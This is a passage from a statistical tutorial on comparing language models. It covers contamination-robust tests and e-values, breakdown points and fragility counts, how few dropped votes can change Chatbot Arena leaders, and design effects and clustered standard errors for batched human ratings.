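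In *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, Saha and Ramdas prove that the product of Huber's clipped ratios is an e-value, and that the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Evaluators can therefore check the evidence after every prompt and stop at any time. The guarantee holds even if the outliers depend on earlier results.

For wins and losses, suppose the null hypothesis is a win rate of 50%, the alternative is 60%, and the mixture share is at most 2%. Outliers can raise 50% to 51% and lower 60% to 58.8%. The evidence starts at 1, and the two clipped ratios are

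- 0.588/0.51 ≈ 1.153 for a win, and
- 0.412/0.49 ≈ 0.841 for a loss.

Under the worst-case null, the average factor is 0.51 × 1.153 + 0.49 × 0.841 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. Saha and Ramdas prove that using the closest pair of null and alternative is enough, so the same test covers every null win rate below 50% and every alternative above 60%.

A won 560 of 1,000 prompts, so the evidence is 1.153^560 × 0.841^440 ≈ 30 (using unrounded factors), and the p-value is at most 0.033. The next table compares this bound with fixed-sample p-values.

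| Assumed contamination | e-value | p-value from 1/e | Fixed-sample p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 | 0.020 | 0.00008 |
| Mixture, 2% | 30 | 0.033 | 0.00086 |
| Total variation, 2% | 11 | 0.091 | 0.0062 |

The e-value increases with the number of wins, so ranking samples of 1,000 by their e-values gives the same test as the corrected sign test, with a p-value of 0.00086. The e-value therefore uses the wins just as efficiently, and the difference between 0.033 and 0.00086 comes mainly from allowing evaluators to stop at any time. At the 0.05 level with a 2% mixture share, the fixed-sample test needs 537 wins in 1,000, while the e-value needs 559 if the evaluators check it only at the end.

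Part of the difference also comes from the choice of alternative. An alternative of about 57% instead of 60% would have given the largest e-value, but that is still only 151, for a p-value of 0.0066. The analyst can't choose the alternative after seeing the result. If A's win rate in the sample is below 54.9%, an e-value computed with a 60% alternative tends to shrink, even though A may be better. Saha and Ramdas offer a version that estimates the alternative before each new observation, using only the earlier ones, and then scales the ratio so that its expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1.

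Early stopping can recover some of the lost efficiency. If A's true win rate is 60% and there are no outliers, the e-value takes about 190 prompts on average to reach 20, while a fixed-sample test with the same 2% allowance needs about 260 prompts for 90% power. If the true win rate is 56%, the e-value's average rises to about 900 prompts, so the advantage depends on the true difference being close to what the analyst expected.

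Saha and Ramdas also simulated scores, drawing 99% from a normal distribution and 1% from a distribution that often produces enormous values. When the null hypothesis was true, the unclipped product fluctuated wildly, but the clipped product did not grow. The clipped product grew steadily when the null was false, and it grew faster when the share of outliers was smaller. They prove that, when a least favourable pair exists, the clipped product has the highest guaranteed growth rate of any e-value for this problem.

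### Misjudging the share of outliers

The corrected sign test, Huber's test and the robust e-value all require a value for ε. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that an analyst who knows only a range for ε gets the best guarantee by designing the test for the top of that range. This can waste a lot of data, because the required sample can grow steeply with ε, but underestimating ε is more dangerous.

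Suppose the contest is even on ordinary prompts and the analyst designs the corrected sign test for 2% outliers, but 5% of prompts are outliers that A always wins. The false positive rate is 23% with 1,000 prompts and 91% with 10,000. A's expected win rate is 52.5%, above the 51% the test allows for, so a larger sample makes a false positive more likely.

The e-value aimed at 60% is less sensitive to outliers. It tends to grow only when the win rate is above 54.9%. At 52.5% it still tends to shrink, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 16%, compared with the intended 5%. This tolerance comes from the distance between the two hypotheses, so an alternative closer to 50% would provide less of it. If 10% of the prompts were outliers and A won all of them, the e-value would tend to grow and would eventually reach 20.

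Even a wide gap between the hypotheses does not always protect a test that underestimates the share of outliers. Vallinayagam and colleagues return to their example with a rare outcome, which has probability 0.02% under the first hypothesis and never occurs under the second. If the actual mixture share is also about 0.02%, outliers can make the rare outcome equally common under both hypotheses, so it carries no information. A test designed for a share of 0.017% still counts each occurrence as evidence for the first hypothesis, and the two common outcomes carry too little information to correct this. If the second hypothesis is true, the probability of a wrong decision then tends to 1 as the sample grows. They prove that such failures can occur under the mixture, total variation and subtractive models, even when the underestimate is a vanishingly small fraction of ε.

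This failure matters mainly for very large samples. With these numbers, a wrong decision becomes 95% likely only at about 16 million prompts. For ordinary evaluations, the simpler error in the sign test is the bigger risk.

Chen and colleagues avoid choosing ε with a method called the Scheffé test. It finds the set of outcomes whose probability differs most between two hypotheses, and picks the hypothesis whose probability for that set is closer to the observed share. For win rates of 50% and 60%, the cut-off is 55%, so A's 560 wins favour 60%. If the total variation distance between the hypotheses is d, the worst-case probabilities of the two errors add up to at most

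4 exp(−n(d − 2ε)²/2),

provided that d is greater than 2ε. Here d is 10%, so the guarantee requires a share below 5%. The analyst can run the test without knowing ε, but still needs a limit on ε to know how reliable the answer is. The test also chooses between two specified win rates and doesn't control the false positive rate at a chosen level such as 0.05, so it can't replace a p-value.

### Medians, trimmed means and averages

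The tests in the timing example also measure differences in different quantities. Geyer (2003) pairs each test with an estimate: the t-test with the mean, the sign test with the median, and the signed-rank test with the Hodges-Lehmann estimate, which is the median of the averages of all pairs of scores. All three estimate the same value when the distribution is symmetric, but when it is skewed they can differ on which model is better.

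Suppose A finishes one minute sooner than B on 90% of tasks but gets stuck and takes 20 minutes longer on the other 10%. The median, the 20% trimmed mean and the Hodges-Lehmann estimate of the time difference all approach a one-minute advantage for A, but A is 1.1 minutes slower on average. With enough tasks, a sign test will show almost conclusively that A is usually faster, but a customer who pays by the minute needs to know which has the lower average time.

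Discarding the loops is right if they come from a faulty server that customers will never use, but if they are part of ordinary use, they belong to P, and a robust test discards some of the most important evidence.

Skewed scores alone are not a reason to choose the sign test for its power. Reineke, Baggett and Elfessi (2003) show in simulations that the t-test can have more power when the population is skewed, although they note that many introductory textbooks recommend the sign test when scores are not normally distributed.

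When the average matters, evaluators can set a time limit in advance and define the score as the time used up to that limit. This changes what the average measures, but it keeps long runs in the average and limits the effect of each outlier. They can then calculate a worst-case p-value for scores on a scale. With 1,000 tasks, a standard deviation of 10 minutes and a largest possible difference of 30 minutes, each percentage point of outliers in the mixture model can shift the average difference by about 0.95 standard errors, three times as much as for wins and losses.

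## Counting how many ratings would reverse the result

The critical share ε* depends on a model of how outliers arise. An analyst can more directly count how many of the observed ratings someone would have to change or drop to reverse the decision. For A's 560 wins in 1,000 prompts, changing 34 ratings or dropping 69 would reverse it.

### The sample breakdown point

Jian Zhang studied this question in *The sample breakdown points of tests* (1996). The sample breakdown point of a test is the smallest share of observations that someone would have to replace with arbitrary values to flip the test's decision. Unlike the level and power breakdown points, it is specific to one dataset.

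At a significance level of 0.05, A needs 527 wins for a significant result. Turning 34 of A's wins into losses leaves 526, so the sample breakdown point is 3.4%. Dropping a win has half the effect, because it narrows A's lead by one vote instead of two. After 69 drops, A has 491 wins in 931 prompts and the p-value is 0.051.

| New conclusion | Wins changed to losses | Wins dropped |
| --- | --- | --- |
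| A's lead is not significant | 34 | 69 |
| B is ahead | 61 | 121 |
| B is significantly ahead | 87 | 169 |

We can also count how many ratings would make a nonsignificant result significant. If A had won only 510 times, the test would not reject the null hypothesis, but it would if 17 of A's losses became wins.

By the normal approximation, the number of rating changes needed to undo significance is (z₀ − 1.645)√n/2. A result with z₀ ≈ 3.8 would lose significance after about 11 changes in 100 prompts, 34 in 1,000, 108 in 10,000 and 340 in 100,000. The count rises with the sample size while the share of ratings falls, so a report should give both.

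The number of changes needed to undo the result also depends on the test. If the scores are time differences and A finishes sooner on 560 of 1,000 tasks, the sign test again requires 34 changes, but one can be enough for the t-test.

Medical researchers use a similar count, the fragility index, for trials with yes-or-no outcomes. *Assessing and visualizing fragility of clinical results with binary outcomes in R* defines it as the smallest number of outcomes that must change for a result to lose or gain significance. A popular version, which *Fragility measures for typical cases* attributes to Walsh and colleagues, changes outcomes only in the group with fewer events.

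### The threshold breakdown point

A test has only two outcomes, so its breakdown point doesn't show how far the changes move the underlying estimate. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, ask how many observations someone must change to move an estimate by a chosen amount, η. They define the threshold breakdown point as

BP_η = m/n, where m is the smallest number of changes that can move the estimate by η or more.

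The m-sensitivity starts from a fixed number of changes, m, and gives the largest amount a statistic can move when at most m observations change. For a win rate over n ratings, it is m/n, since each changed rating moves the rate by 1/n. For an average of unbounded scores, one changed score can move the average by any amount.

Robust estimates lie between these cases. Ke and Avella Medina give exact formulas for a family of estimates θ̂ that solve

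Σψ(xᵢ − θ̂) = 0,

where ψ never decreases. In Huber's estimate, ψ leaves distances of up to δ unchanged and clips longer ones to δ or −δ. The most harmful way to lower the estimate is to move the m largest scores to minus infinity, where each adds −δ to the sum.

For the ten time differences in the earlier coding example, Huber's estimate with δ = 5 is a 7-minute advantage for A.

| Scores changed | Largest movement (minutes) | Lowest possible estimate (minutes) |
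| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 8.3 | −1.3 |
| 5 | unlimited | unlimited |

It takes four changes to erase the 7-minute advantage, so the threshold breakdown point for η = 7 is 40%.

The m-sensitivity also determines when a test changes its decision. Many tests reject when the null value θ₀ lies outside an interval around the estimate. If the standard error is fixed, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level stops rejecting once m changes can lower the estimate by

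θ̂ − θ₀ − 1.645 × (standard error).

For A's win rate, this margin is 6 − 1.645 × 1.58 = 3.4 percentage points, or 34 ratings. For the time differences, it is 4.0 minutes with the standard error fixed at 1.8 minutes, so three changes are enough.

When the standard error is estimated from the same data, changing a score can affect both the estimate and its standard error. Zhang kept the test's cut-off fixed. Ke and Avella Medina let it vary and put separate bounds on the two effects, which usually gives a range for the breakdown point instead of a single value.

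In simulations, they drew samples of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observations from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means from −2 to 2. They kept the samples that rejected a mean of zero and calculated the share of observations that would have to change to undo the rejection. For all four tests, this share, called the breakdown point, was smallest when the true mean was near zero and increased with the distance from zero. Larger samples raised it only slightly. No outliers were added to the samples, so the low breakdown points came from small effects.

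The breakdown point depends on the sample, so it has sampling error. If A's true win rate is 56%, most samples of 1,000 prompts would take between 3 and 65 changes to lose significance, and about 2% would not be significant even before any changes. For more complex estimates, Ke and Avella Medina use a multiplier bootstrap. It gives each observation a random weight with mean 1 and variance 1, recalculates the m-sensitivity or breakdown point, and repeats this many times to obtain a confidence interval. Because the weights are unequal, the method moves a share m/n of the total weight instead of m whole observations. They prove that these intervals are valid in large samples under certain conditions.

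They apply the method to a trial of whether calcium lowers blood pressure in 10 men taking calcium and 11 taking a placebo. The original data show no significant effect. Changing one man's measurement can make the result significant at the 0.05 level but not at the 0.001 level, where even the upper end of the 95% bootstrap interval for the effect of one change falls short of the cut-off. One man is a tenth of the calcium group, so this fragility is unsurprising and is not evidence that any measurement was wrong.

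### How few votes can change a leaderboard

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, ask how many votes someone would have to drop to change the leader of a public ranking. They studied Chatbot Arena and several similar platforms, which rank models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to votes between pairs of answers. It gives each language model i a score θᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability

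1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

The fitted scores are those that make the observed votes most probable. With only A and B, the fitted difference is ln(560/440) ≈ 0.24, and the order reverses once B has more wins than A. With many language models, each model's score also depends on its results against all the others.

Checking every set of votes is impossible. *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*, an article from MIT News, notes that there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to choose 57 votes from 57,000. Huang and colleagues instead adapt an approximation that Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed for economics. To check whether the top k models would change, it works as follows:

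1. Fit the scores to all the votes and choose two models, one inside the top k and one outside, starting with the closest pair.
2. Give every vote a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the gap between the two scores would shrink as each vote's weight fell.
3. Drop the votes that shrink the gap fastest, up to the permitted share.
4. Fit the scores again without those votes and check whether the order has reversed.

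For A and B, each of A's wins contributes about 1/560 to the gap, so the approximation predicts that closing it requires dropping about 135 of them. The exact number is 120, and dropping one more puts B ahead. Because the last step uses an exact fit, any reversal the method reports is real. The method can still miss a smaller set of votes that reverses the result, especially when several votes matter together but none has a large effect alone, so the counts below are upper limits on the smallest number of votes that would change the leader.

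| Ranking | Votes or games | Dropped to change the leader | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
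| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, dropping two votes makes two preview versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. Dropping three votes changes the top five, and dropping one changes the top ten. Neither human nor AI judges produced consistently more fragile rankings.

MT-bench is the most robust of the language model rankings. Its 80 questions were written to distinguish models by skills such as mathematics and reasoning, and its human raters were experts, mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that these features explain why it is more robust than Chatbot Arena, where anyone can submit a prompt and vote.

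That may be part of the explanation, but the rankings also differ in ways unrelated to quality. The average model appears in a third of the votes in MT-bench, which compares six models, but in fewer than 5% of those in Chatbot Arena, whose data include at least 45. Every vote dropped in the Chatbot Arena experiments involved at least one of the two models that swapped places. Most of the 57,477 votes therefore had little effect on which model came first, but they all count in the denominator of the 0.003%.

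### Small margins and bad data

A few votes can reverse a near-tie even if every vote is sound, so the two votes don't show that Chatbot Arena's data are bad. Suppose A and B are equally good and 10,000 careful raters each cast one independent vote. In about two thirds of such evaluations, dropping 1% of the votes would be enough to change the leader.

Huang and colleagues' checks suggest that the top two models on Chatbot Arena were almost exactly tied. The leader changed in 23% of trials when they dropped 1% of the votes at random, and in 3% when they dropped 0.1%. If the estimated gap between the two scores is normally distributed, both figures imply that it was only about 0.06 or 0.07 standard errors. Any sensible confidence interval would also have shown a tie.

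They also varied the margin directly. When they removed all votes involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required dropping 38 votes instead of 2. When they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, it required dropping 63. The remaining votes were no better than before, but the leader no longer had close rivals. The basketball ranking is consistent with this, since NBA results contain no misclicks, yet dropping 17 of 109,892 games changes the top team.

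The two Chatbot Arena votes look odd. Both prompts were about programming, and each time a GPT-4 model lost to a much lower-ranked one. GPT-5.1, which Huang and colleagues used as a judge, predicted that most users would have preferred the GPT-4 answers. In the MIT News article, Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, says that the voters may have misclicked or not paid attention. However, the search favours upsets, because a vote has more influence when the fitted model gives its result a low probability. A model that should beat a weaker one 95% of the time still loses one comparison in 20, and the search will find some of those losses. Estimating how common bad votes are would require inspecting a random sample.

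Huang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb in their conference slides that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. In a comparison of two models, dropping less than 1% of the votes can reverse the lead only if the winning margin is below 1%, meaning the winner has less than 50.5% of the votes. Suppose A wins just under 50.5% of a million independent, accurate votes. The result is nearly 10 standard errors from a tie, so A is almost certainly better, but the finding would still be questionable under this rule.

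Studies of the fragility index have found the same problem. *The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates* examined 66 trials and found a rank correlation of −0.857 between the index and the p-value. For A and B, the count is an exact function of the p-value when the number of prompts is fixed. *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it to evaluate results* compares the index to post-hoc power, a discredited statistic that is also a transformed p-value.

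A small count matters more when scores are unbounded, because a few extreme values may be producing the result. Broderick and colleagues re-examined a trial of small loans with about 16,500 households, which estimated that the loans lowered business profits by $4.55 per fortnight. Dropping one household changed this to a gain of $0.40 and cut the standard error from $5.88 to $3.19. The original estimate was within one standard error of zero, so its sign was already uncertain. But the large fall in the standard error shows that this household was extreme, which the count alone would not reveal.

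Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, offer a formal test of whether a set of observations has more influence than chance would explain. They set the suspect observations aside, divide the rest into blocks and find the greatest influence in each block. They then fit a distribution to these maximums and use it to calculate how unusual the suspect set's influence is.

In a law school dataset, dropping 77 of 20,800 observations reverses the sign of an estimate and makes the new estimate significant, but the influence of those 77 observations is within the expected range. In a Boston housing dataset, dropping six of 506 observations makes the effect of crime on house prices non-significant, and a test for excessive influence shows that their influence is excessive (p = 0.001). The number of observations that overturn a result thus does not reliably show whether they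 are abnormal. The test covers only linear regression, so it does not apply directly to Bradley–Terry rankings.

### The case for checking anyway

Broderick and colleagues agree that a small count doesn't require bad data. They show that in a simple regression with a correct model and no abnormal observations, fragility depends mainly on the ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the size of the change that would reverse the conclusion, and the noise is the estimate's standard error multiplied by √n. This product does not shrink as data accumulate, so collecting more data does not make a conclusion about a small effect less fragile.

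They argue for the check because a result may not generalize. The abstract of a 2026 keynote about the ranking study, given at the machine learning conference ICML, says that the tasks behind a ranking are usually not a perfect random sample of future tasks. If a tiny share of the votes decides the winner, a slightly different mix of tasks could produce another winner. Huang and colleagues add that bootstrap confidence intervals assume independent draws from the target population, while the data-dropping count does not. The check also identifies specific votes for people to inspect. Broderick and colleagues recommend keeping a fragile result but being more cautious about applying it to other populations.

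This is a good reason not to choose a model just because it leads by two votes, but a confidence interval for the difference would also show that such a small lead is uncertain. The check is more informative when the interval separates the models. Some rankings treat models as tied if their bootstrap intervals overlap. By that method, Webdev Arena had a single leader, but dropping 160 of its 10,501 votes (1.5%) ended its sole lead. This is similar to dropping 69 of A's wins to make its lead non-significant.

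### Comparing the count with the critical share

For wins and losses, the count and the critical share come from the same calculation. Changing 34 ratings gives the 3.4% critical share for replacement contamination. Dropping 69 gives the 6.9% share for outliers placed without seeing the data, which is close to the mixture's 6.7%. The count adds no information to a report that already includes the matching critical share, but readers may find "34 ratings out of 1,000" easier to judge.

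Either number has to be compared with a plausible number of faults. For example, in 42.4% of the trials in the neonatal study, the number of patients lost to follow-up exceeded the fragility index, so their missing outcomes could have changed the conclusion.

A large count doesn't guarantee that the result is right either. Suppose A and B are equally good, but bots cast 20% of the 1,000 votes, all for A. A then wins about 600 votes, and it takes about 150 drops to make the lead non-significant. The result easily passes the 1% rule but is wrong because of the 200 fake votes.

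Changing values and dropping them can also give very different answers. In the ten-task example, changing one task's time can undo the t-test's result, but undoing it by dropping tasks takes four drops. The difference is larger in the earlier safety test, which had no failures on 400 prompts and a limit of 1%. That result stays significant after 101 prompts are dropped, but a single hidden failure undoes it. Broderick and colleagues mention missing data as a reason to use their check, but dropping observed passes can't show what a missing failure would do.

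## When ratings in a batch depend on one another

The calculations so far assume that each prompt gives one independent win or loss. Human ratings usually arrive in batches, each from one rater, one session or one team. Ratings within a batch depend on one another, which makes the ordinary p-value too small.

Suppose that 250 raters each compare A's and B's answers to 20 prompts, and that A wins 2,650 of the 5,000 ratings, or 53%. If the ratings were independent, the test statistic would be

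z = 0.03/√(0.25/5,000) ≈ 4.2,

for a p-value of about 0.00001.

### Where the correlation comes from

Because raters' tastes differ, each rater has a personal win rate for A, which is the rate that would emerge if they rated a huge number of prompts. Let τ² be the variance of this rate across raters. If two ratings by one rater have nothing else in common, their covariance is τ². The variance of a single rating is about 1/4, so the correlation between the two ratings is

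ρ = τ²/(1/4) = 4τ².

Statisticians call ρ the intraclass correlation. Even a value of 0.1 implies that personal win rates have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so about a third of raters would prefer A less than 37% or more than 69% of the time.

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) traced such differences in their own benchmark. Three fluent Bangla speakers scored from 1 to 5 how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured a sentence's emotion. One rater's scores rose by 0.33 points for each additional emoji and another's by 0.09, while the third's showed no clear effect. The best and worst models' average scores differed by only 0.34 points, so a rater who liked emojis could easily favour a model that used many of them.

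The three raters' average scores were 2.9, 4.4 and 3.3, but a generous rater who scores every model raises all the models' scores equally, so the generosity cancels out when models are compared. For a comparison, the relevant correlation is between differences in score, which reflects only rater habits that favour one model over another.

Ratings of the same prompt are correlated too. If B's answer contains an obvious bug, most raters will notice it. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that A's probability of winning varies uniformly from 0 to 1 across prompts. That probability has a variance of 1/12 and a single rating has a variance of 1/4, so two ratings of one prompt have a correlation of (1/12)/(1/4) = 1/3. The correlation is higher if the raters also see the same pair of answers, because their ratings then share the random variation in how each model responded.

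### The design effect

Let σ² be the variance of one rating and k the number of ratings per rater. The variance of a rater's total number of wins for A is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ² = kσ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ].

For independent ratings it would be kσ². Adding up the totals of independent raters multiplies both quantities by the number of raters, so their ratio stays the same. This ratio is the design effect,

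1 + (k − 1)ρ.

In the earlier example of duplicated prompts, k was 2 and ρ was 1, so the design effect was 2. With 20 ratings per rater and ρ = 0.1, it is 2.9. The standard error is √2.9 ≈ 1.7 times as large as the naive one, so z falls from 4.2 to 2.5 and the p-value rises to 0.006. The 5,000 ratings contain about as much information as 1,724 independent ones.

The next table shows the same 5,000 ratings divided among different numbers of raters, with ρ fixed at 0.1 and A's win rate at 53%. The last column is the probability that the uncorrected test gives a significant result in A's favor at the 0.05 level when the models are equally good.

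| Raters | Ratings each | Design effect | Corrected z | Corrected p-value | False positives without correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 4.2 | 0.00001 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 0.0002 | 8% |
| 250 | 20 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.006 | 17% |
| 50 | 100 | 10.9 | 1.3 | 0.10 | 31% |
| 10 | 500 | 50.9 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 41% |

Asking the same people for more ratings soon adds little information. With 250 raters and ρ = 0.1, the equivalent number of independent ratings cannot exceed 250/0.1 = 2,500. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, points out that even tiny correlations matter when batches are large. If each rater supplies 500 ratings, a correlation of 0.01 produces a design effect of about 6.

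Uneven batches increase the design effect. The formula still works if k is the sum of the squared batch sizes divided by the total number of ratings. Suppose 50 raters supply 60 ratings each and the other 200 supply 10 each. The average batch is still 20 ratings, but k is now 40, so the design effect is 4.9 and the p-value is 0.028.

Many datasets don't record who gave which rating, so an analyst can't estimate ρ from them. The analyst can still calculate how large ρ would have to be to make the result non-significant. With 20 ratings per rater, A's lead remains significant at the 0.05 level for any ρ below about 0.30.

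### Clustered standard errors

If the data do identify the raters, the analyst can estimate the standard error without assuming a value for ρ. At a 53% win rate, the expected number of wins per rater is 10.6. The clustered standard error is

SE = (1/5,000) × √[Σ(wins with this rater − 10.6)²],

where the sum is over the 250 raters. This is Miller's formula applied to wins and losses. With independent ratings, the raters' totals would have a standard deviation of 2.2 wins and the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points. With ρ = 0.1, the totals have a standard deviation of 3.8 wins and the standard error is 1.2 points. When batches are equal in size, an ordinary t-test on the 250 raters' win rates gives almost exactly the same answer.

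The size of the correction varies by benchmark. Miller found that it raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which has 250 math questions, each in ten languages. That increase implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on different versions of the same question. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

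Clustered standard errors allow any pattern of correlation within a batch, but they require many independent batches, none of which dominates the total. The analyst also has to choose the right batches. If a rater works in several sessions, clustering by session misses the correlation between that rater's sessions. MacKinnon and colleagues report that clustering at too fine a level causes many false positives, and that the problem gets worse as batches grow. Clustering at too coarse a level reduces power and can also cause some false positives, especially when it leaves few batches. MacKinnon and colleagues describe two rules of thumb for choosing the level. One is to use the coarsest feasible level, and the other is to use the level with the largest standard error. The second is safer when there are few coarse batches.

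### Ratings that share a prompt or a rater

Now suppose the 5,000 ratings cover 1,000 prompts, with five raters per prompt, and software spreads the prompts among the raters. Two ratings may share a rater or a prompt, so dividing the ratings into separate batches can't capture all the dependence. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) calls this structure "cross-classified".

Two-way clustering calculates one variance with the ratings clustered by rater and another with them clustered by prompt. It adds the two and subtracts the variance clustered by rater and prompt together, which both of them include:

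V = V(rater) + V(prompt) − V(rater and prompt).

If no rater sees a prompt twice, the last term is the ordinary variance. With the correlation of 1/3 between ratings of the same prompt, the design effect is 2.9 + 2.33 − 1 ≈ 4.2. A's z falls to 2.1 and its p-value rises to 0.02. If the claim concerns only these 1,000 prompts, clustering by rater is enough.

Two-way clustering needs many raters and many prompts. Because the formula subtracts a term, the estimated variance can be negative. MacKinnon and colleagues mention omitting that term as one solution, though the theory behind two-way clustering was still developing when they wrote.

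A mixed model describes the dependence explicitly. For wins and losses, it might be

log-odds that A wins = μ + (rater effect) + (prompt effect),

where each set of effects has a normal distribution whose variance the software estimates. The null hypothesis is that μ is at most zero. Such a model copes well with uneven assignments, and it separates variation between raters from variation between prompts. This helps with planning. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* fitted one to ratings of dialogues, with about five raters per dialogue. The 2026 study found that additional raters soon bring little benefit, and that they can't make up for dialogues that barely differ in quality.

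Leaving out the rater effect can produce false discoveries. Maurer and colleagues reanalysed 13,036 ratings of how offensive 1,500 online comments were. An earlier analysis, which included an effect for each comment but not for each rater, had found differences between demographic groups of raters. When Maurer and colleagues added a rater effect, no rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own. A rater's age is the same in all of that rater's ratings, so the precision of an estimated age effect depends mainly on the number of raters, which was 262, rather than the number of ratings.

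A mixed model is valid only if it includes the right effects. If raters score each model separately on a scale, a single effect per rater accounts for how generous the rater is but not for a preference for one model, so the analyst must add an effect for each combination of rater and model. Even these effects may be too simple, because a rater who likes emojis favours A only on prompts where A uses more of them, which makes some pairs of that rater's ratings more strongly correlated than others. MacKinnon and colleagues therefore prefer clustered standard errors to a detailed model of the correlation.

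### Resampling and permuting whole batches

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data with replacement. For batched ratings, the analyst draws 250 raters, keeps all 20 ratings from each, recalculates A's win rate and repeats this thousands of times. The recalculated win rates will have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Drawing 5,000 individual ratings instead would break up the batches and give the naive estimate of 0.7 points.

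The evalci library by Chandrahas has a function that resamples whole clusters in this way. According to its documentation, the standard intervals for wins and losses, including Clopper-Pearson, require independent scores. The exact binomial calculations used earlier for the worst-case p-value also require this, so they don't apply to batched ratings without modification.

Some evaluation designs make resampling simple. If a platform gives each set of 20 prompts to its own team of five raters, the 5,000 ratings form 50 batches of 100. Ratings that share a rater or a prompt are always in the same batch, so resampling the 50 batches accounts for both kinds of dependence. As with clustered standard errors, this works only if there are enough batches to represent the variety in the population.

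A permutation test asks how often random relabelling of A and B would produce a lead as large as the observed one. To respect the batches, the analyst swaps the labels for all of a rater's ratings or for none of them:

1. For each rater, subtract B's wins from A's wins.
2. Add up these margins. In the example, the total is 2,650 − 2,350 = 300.
3. Reverse the sign of each rater's margin with probability one half, and add them up again.
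4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is the share of totals that are at least 300.

This gives a p-value of about 0.007 in the example, close to the 0.006 from the design effect. The test is exact if, under the null hypothesis, each rater is as likely to favour A by a given margin as to favour B by the same margin. This condition can fail even when the average win rate is one half, for example if most raters lean slightly towards A and a few strongly prefer B. With many raters, the test is still approximately valid.

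### Too few raters

The clustered standard error is itself an estimate. The estimated variance is typically off by about 9% with 250 raters and about 70% with five. The formula above also underestimates the variance on average when there are few raters. If the raters have batches of equal size and their win rates are roughly normal, using the formula with the usual cutoff of 1.645 gives false positives 8% of the time with 10 raters and 11% with five.

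For G raters, the analyst can fix this by multiplying the standard error by √(G/(G − 1)) and taking the cutoff from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. With five raters, the cutoff is 2.13. Unequal batches need more care. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap as a routine check. For a win rate, this is like reversing whole batches at random, but it compares t-statistics instead of totals. They also suggest leaving out each batch in turn and recalculating the estimate, to see whether the result depends heavily on one batch.

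A permutation test can't produce a very small p-value from few batches. Five batches have 2⁵ = 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.031. With four batches it is 0.063, so the result can't be significant at the 0.05 level.

In Sadab and Sakhawat's benchmark, whether the models differed significantly depended on how the test treated raters. Three raters each scored all eight models on 290 sentences, giving 6,960 scores. Sadab and Sakhawat compared the models with an F-test, which divides the variation between the models' averages by a measure of noise. F was 18.6 and the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶ when that measure was the leftover variation in individual scores, but F was 0.59 and the p-value was 0.76 when it was the raters' disagreement about the models. The number of significant differences among the 28 pairs of models fell from 19 to zero. Dropping one rater changed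 the top model in two of the three possible cases, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked anywhere from first to last.

The eight models may still differ in quality, because a test with three raters has little power to detect a difference. Rating more sentences would hardly have helped, since the uncertainty from raters' preferences shrinks only as the number of raters grows. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that 27 raters would be enough for a reliable ranking. That may be optimistic, because an F value below 1 is no evidence of a real difference between the models.

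The smaller p-value does apply to the narrower question of whether these three people prefer some models to others. *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a 2026 tutorial, makes the same distinction for panels of language models that act as raters. It says that analysts may treat the panel as fixed if they claim only to describe that panel's judgments, and that they should state whether they are making this narrower claim. A single language model that supplies all 5,000 ratings is one rater, however many times it runs, so its ratings can't show how much the result would change with another rater.

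### What tracking raters does to p-values

Early research on how many ratings an evaluation needs left out the dependence between a rater's answers. Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, simulated two models and a pool of human raters to compare p-values estimated from one test set with the true values. They found that variation among responses to the same item had a large effect on the estimates.

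Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted the simulator to real datasets and concluded that even five to ten responses per item are often too few. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item to get significant results for average error, a common measure. For a fixed total number of ratings, average error benefited from more ratings per item, while a count of the items on which each model did better benefited from more items. They treated each person's ratings of different items as independent and listed this as a limitation.

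Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, removed that assumption by resampling real ratings. They compared three schemes:

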